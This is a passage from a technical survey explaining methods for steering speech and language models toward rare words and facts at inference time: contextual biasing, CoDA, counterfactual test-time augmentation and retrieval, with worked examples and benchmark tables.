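Several of the token-level methods therefore limit the weight of the rarest tokens. Zhang and colleagues treat every token seen fewer than 10 times as if it had appeared 10 times. Gu and colleagues' second formula gives the very rarest tokens little extra weight. It did better than their first on the noisier Chinese–English data and worse on the two cleaner datasets. Such limits also reduce the extra weight given to real rare words, because a surname and a typing error that each appear once have the same frequency.

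## Directing the model to rare items when it is used

Reweighting happens during training, when developers don't yet know which rare words a particular user will need. A clinic or court can supply the names of its patients or witnesses only once the system is in use. Several methods therefore keep the trained weights fixed and change how the model produces each output, as the penalty on early endings did in translation.

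Ordinary decoding can make rare items even less likely to appear in a model's output. Badhe and colleagues point out that common sampling methods discard the least likely tokens at each step, so a correct but rare token may have no chance of being chosen.

### Adding a bonus for expected words

Huber and Waibel (2026) note in *How to Recognize New Words* that rare words in speech, such as a person's name or a technical term, usually carry more meaning than the words around them. Yet a speech recognizer's errors on these words barely affect its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, as in the earlier example of the witnesses' names.

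Contextual biasing gives the recognizer a list of words to expect. In the classical version, the system splits each listed word into tokens and adds a bonus to any token that begins or continues one of them:

new score = log P(token | audio, earlier tokens) + λ

*Efficient Trie-based Biasing using K-step Prediction for Rare Word Recognition* (Kwok and Yip, 2025) sets the bonus λ to 3, which multiplies a token's probability by about 20 relative to tokens that get no bonus.

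Suppose the list contains "Bonham" and "Bulan", and the speaker says "Bulan". The opening sounds are similar, so the model might give "Bon" a probability of 0.5 and "Bu" 0.4. Both tokens begin a listed word and receive the same bonus, so "Bon" stays ahead. If the next token is "lan" instead of "ham", the system has given a bonus to the start of "Bonham" even though the output doesn't contain that word.

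The usual remedy is to revoke the bonus at that point. This requires beam search, because the system can switch to "Bulan" only if it has kept that candidate. Greedy decoding keeps only the best token at each step, so it cannot switch. Beam search takes more computation than greedy decoding.

Kwok and Yip avoid revocation by checking the next token before awarding the bonus. They gave Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, an extra layer that predicts the token after next. "Bon" now gets the bonus only if "ham" is among the ten most likely tokens to follow it. In the example, "ham" is not, so only "Bu" gets the bonus, and it easily overtakes "Bon". They looked only one token further ahead than usual because Whisper had difficulty predicting more with so little training data.

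They tested the method on recordings of people in Singapore asking for directions, in which about 15% of the words were rare. Each list contained the rare words in the recording plus some irrelevant words, called distractors. The table shows the word error rate of the small version of Whisper.

| Method | 10 distractors (%) | 100 distractors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 30.86 | 30.86 |
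| Fine-tuned on synthetic speech | 16.29 | 16.29 |
| Fine-tuned, with ordinary bonuses | 12.56 | 14.57 |
| Fine-tuned, with look-ahead | 12.19 | 12.64 |

The full method cut the error rate from 30.86% to 12.19%, but most of this improvement came from fine-tuning on ten hours of computer-generated speech. Look-ahead contributed only 0.37 points with 10 distractors and 1.93 points with 100, when there were more wrong words to reward. These figures come from greedy decoding, so they compare look-ahead with bonuses that the system never revokes. Fine-tuning on real recordings, without any list, gave a lower error rate of 10.04%. The full method still got about a fifth of the listed words wrong.

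Sudo, Fujita and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM-Biasing*, removed the problem of partial words by turning each listed word into a single new token, so the model can output "alligator" in one step instead of building it from "all", "ig", "at" and "or". They trained only the parts they added to the original speech model. On clear audiobook recordings, the error rate on listed words fell from 15.5% to 3.9% with a list of 100 words, but only to 6.9% with 2,000, because longer lists contain more words that sound alike.

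### Speech language models and false insertions

A speech language model accepts both audio and a written prompt, so a user can put the expected words in the prompt. Huber and Waibel compared three such models with two versions of Whisper they had extended to use word lists. Method A searches the list for a relevant entry and can select none. Method B creates a new token for each entry, following the design of Sudo and colleagues. The table shows errors on rare words in speech from YouTube.

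| System | No list (%) | Correct words only (%) | Correct words and 250 distractors (%) | 250 distractors only (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whisper, method A | 48.1 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 50.1 |
| Whisper, method B | 48.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8 | 24.5 | 48.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 48.9 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2 | 4.2 | 27.9 | 59.5 |

With a short, accurate list, two of the speech language models did slightly better than method B. With 250 distractors they did far worse, while method B still made few errors. On clear audiobook recordings, however, Qwen3-Omni had the lowest error rate even with the long list (3.8%, compared with 4.7% for method B). The speech language models also recognized words more reliably when they appeared near the beginning of the prompt.

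The main drawback of method B is false insertions, in which the system writes a listed word that nobody said. In recordings of companies' earnings calls, a list of 250 irrelevant words that included none of the right ones raised its error rate on rare words from 18.7% to 29.0% and its overall word error rate from 13.5% to 16.0%. A list of the wrong words can therefore be worse than no list. Method A's error rate on rare words rose only to 22.0%, but it gained less from a good list.

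Filtering the list before giving it to the model can help. Huber and Waibel used Qwen3-Omni to check whether each word on the list occurred in the recording, then gave the speech language models only the words that passed. With 250 distractors, VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on the YouTube recordings fell from 27.9% to 8.7%, still above method B's 6.7%. The filter needs a separate pass over the audio for every word on the list.

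Speech language models can also use a description of the topic. A prompt about eastern Asia might help the model choose "Far East" over the similar-sounding "forest", although Huber and Waibel did not measure this.

### Finding and strengthening a suppressed cue

A written prompt often already contains the rare cue, so nobody needs to supply a list, but a more frequent association suppresses the cue. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the log-linear law of overshadowing, also developed CoDA, which finds the suppressed cue and strengthens its effect without further training. CoDA adjusts the probabilities separately for each prompt, whereas LASER deletes parts of the weights for every input.

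One of their examples asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. A Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, apparently because "machine learning" outweighed "African". CoDA handles such a prompt, X, in four steps:

1. Mask a word, such as "African", to create a second prompt, X′.
2. Run the model on both prompts and keep the plausible next tokens, meaning those with at least 1% of the highest probability.
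3. Compare the two sets of predictions to decide whether the masked word was suppressed. If not, mask another word and try again.
4. Subtract the tendency that remains without the word, and choose the token with the highest score.

The score for a token y that is plausible with both prompts is

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′).

A negative score means that the token is more likely without the cue. For tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt, CoDA replaces the second term with the lowest log p(y | X′) among the tokens with negative scores, which prevents a tiny probability from producing an enormous score.

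The following probabilities are invented, and each name counts as one token:

| Next token | With "African" | With "African" masked | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.500 | 0.600 | −0.18 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.008 | 0.010 | −0.22 |
| A researcher from Africa | 0.100 | 0.004 | 2.30 |

The African researcher's probability of 0.004 is below the threshold for the masked prompt, so the score is ln 0.100 − ln 0.010, or 2.30. To decide whether "African" was suppressed, CoDA adds up the negative scores and the scores of the tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt. The total here is 1.90. CoDA treats a positive total as a sign of overshadowing, so it uses the new scores and chooses the African researcher instead of Bengio.

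Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on three benchmarks. Memo Trap includes the altered proverbs mentioned earlier, NQ-Swap tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it has learned, and Overshadowing is their own dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | With CoDA | Mistral 7B | With CoDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
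| Memo Trap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Memo Trap, translation | 47.5 | 56.2 | 49.4 | 58.6 |
| Memo Trap, hate speech | 9.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| Memo Trap, science | 33.4 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 43.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Overshadowing, time | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowing, synthetic | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The team highlights gains of 13.1 points on Memo Trap, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 27.9 on Overshadowing, which are the largest for each benchmark across both models and all its tasks. But CoDA improved every result in the table and did better than the alternatives, including step-by-step reasoning and asking the model to review its answer. Even with CoDA, both models failed more than 70% of the NQ-Swap questions.

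CoDA cannot help if the model ignores the cue completely, because masking the cue then changes nothing and every score is zero. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that suppressed information was harder to recover as overshadowing grew stronger. The score also measures how much the cue raises a token's probability proportionally, regardless of how likely the token is, so a token that rises from 1% to 9% would beat one that rises from 10% to 80%.

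All three benchmarks focus on prompts that conflict with the usual answer. They therefore do not measure how often the subtraction would make a correct answer wrong in ordinary use, where the usual association often helps.

### Averaging over edited inputs

CoDA searches for a cue the model neglects, whereas counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA) addresses a known cue that influences the model too much. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) studies two examples. In one, a model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender. In the other, a model grades a solution to a mathematics problem, and the shortcut is a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution.

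For each input x, an editor creates one version for every value of the shortcut, such as a biography of a man and an otherwise identical biography of a woman. The model makes a prediction for each version, and CTTA averages them:

f(x) = Σ w(s) p(paralegal | x edited to s)

Here s is a value of the shortcut, and the weights w(s) add up to one. With fixed weights and perfect edits, the gender in the original biography no longer affects the result.

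Suppose that in the training data 95% of attorneys are men and 95% of paralegals are women, with equal numbers in each occupation. A biography mentions duties that, if gender were unknown, would imply an 80% probability that the person is a paralegal, or odds of 4 to 1. A well-trained model divides these odds by 19 (0.95/0.05) if the biography is about a man and multiplies them by 19 if it is about a woman. It therefore gives "paralegal" a probability of 17% for the man and 99% for the woman.

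Equal weights give an average of 58%, not 80%. The averages still rank biographies in the right order, because stronger evidence in the text raises both predictions, but the probabilities are wrong.

The right weight for each gender is its share among training biographies with the same job-related content. In this example, the share of women is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for men. The weighted average is then 0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 = 0.80, which is the correct value.

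### Why the right weights are hard to know

The model's predictions and unlabeled test data are generally not enough to work out these shares. The predictions of 17% and 99% show how much changing the gender shifts the answer, but not how much of the shift comes from each gender. A model could make the same two predictions after training on data in which 1% of paralegals and about 78% of attorneys were men. The job-related content alone would then imply a probability of 94%, not 80%, and the correct weights would be different.

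Test biographies without labels show how many men and women there are now, but they are not enough because they don't show how gender and occupation were related in training. That relationship may also have changed, which is the reason for removing the shortcut.

Matton and colleagues therefore estimate the weights from the probability that the model assigns to the text of each edited version. If the model assigns the version about a woman three times the probability of another version, it gets three times the weight. These estimates are correct only if the model's text probabilities match its training data and the edited versions differ only in the shortcut. A clumsy edit could make one version less likely for reasons unrelated to gender.

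The full method, Select-CTTA, uses the estimated weights only if three checks pass, and otherwise uses equal weights. The shortcut must shift predictions enough to matter, the weights must not be the same for most inputs, and they must vary with the content in the direction that the predictions imply. These checks need no labels, but passing them does not prove that the weights are right.

The team fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a strong shortcut, then tested them on data where the association was reversed, absent or the same as in training. The table shows the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) for models trained to predict the input text as well as the label.

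| Task and method | Association reversed | No association | Same as in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, no correction | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 |
| Mathematics, Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Occupation, no correction | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 |
| Occupation, Select-CTTA | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.921 |

The corrected scores barely depend on the association, as intended. They are lower than the uncorrected scores when the association matches training, because the method discards a cue that still works. On mathematics, 0.725 is only a moderate score. Averaging can remove the influence of the user's opinion, but it does not make the model better at checking proofs.

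Models without fine-tuning gained much less on occupations than on mathematics. With the association reversed, Select-CTTA raised their AUROC from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations and from 0.113 to 0.609 on mathematics. A user's opinion is also easier to edit than gender, since it occupies a single sentence. To change gender in the biographies, the team had one Claude model rewrite names, pronouns and titles and another check the results.

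### Looking up rarely mentioned facts

Adjusting predictions cannot help when a model has never learned the fact it needs. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PopQA, dividing the questions by how often the subject appeared. On the rarest subjects, retrieval raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, from 22.7% to 41.4%. On the most frequent subjects, it rose only from 50.3% to 52.1%.

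The search step can also favor a more familiar match over the rare item. For a question about where Pope John XIX was born, a standard retriever returned a page about John X of Antioch, a modern church leader. This retriever represents questions and passages as vectors, and the shared name "John" counted for more than the rare numeral. Its top ten results included a passage containing the answer for 52.3% of questions about the rarest subjects. Further training on generated questions about little-known subjects raised this to 74.5%. The improved retriever still had trouble with unusually spelled names, for which simple word matching can work better.

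Retrieval may also help a model recall what it has already learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the leading models store rare facts almost as reliably as popular ones but have much more trouble recalling the rare ones. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) gave Pythia-12B documents retrieved from its own public training data. Without further training, its score on general-knowledge questions (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose from 30.8 to 40.0.

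Irrelevant documents can undo the benefit. When Kusuma and colleagues trained the model to answer from a document, assuming it was always relevant, the score fell to 19.7. Adding a classifier to reject unsuitable documents raised the score to 58.6.

### What each method must know in advance

These methods require different kinds of knowledge before they can help:

| Method | What it needs | What can go wrong |
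|---|---|---|
| Contextual biasing | A list of words that are likely to occur | The system inserts a listed word that nobody said |
| CoDA | A cue in the prompt that still has some effect | It strengthens the wrong word or rejects a correct usual answer |
| CTTA | The suspected shortcut and all its possible values | Other shortcuts remain, and a useful cue may be lost |
| Retrieval | A source that contains the fact | A passage about something more familiar misleads the model |

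Only CoDA can search for the problem before someone has identified it, but it must rerun the model for each word it masks. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. Retrieval needs no access to the model's internals, so it is often the easiest method to add to an existing chatbot.

None of the four methods is well suited to the car-wash question. "Drive" is a common word, and a bonus for it would produce the wrong answer for someone buying a gift card. CoDA can mask only words in the prompt, which never states that the car has to be at the car wash. CTTA could change the distance and average the answers, but most of the models tested earlier favored walking at every short distance, so the result would depend on which distances the editor chose. A document about car washes is unlikely to mention that the car has to be there, because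 this is so obvious. Instructions to look for unstated requirements address the problem more directly, but they had mixed results in the tests described earlier.
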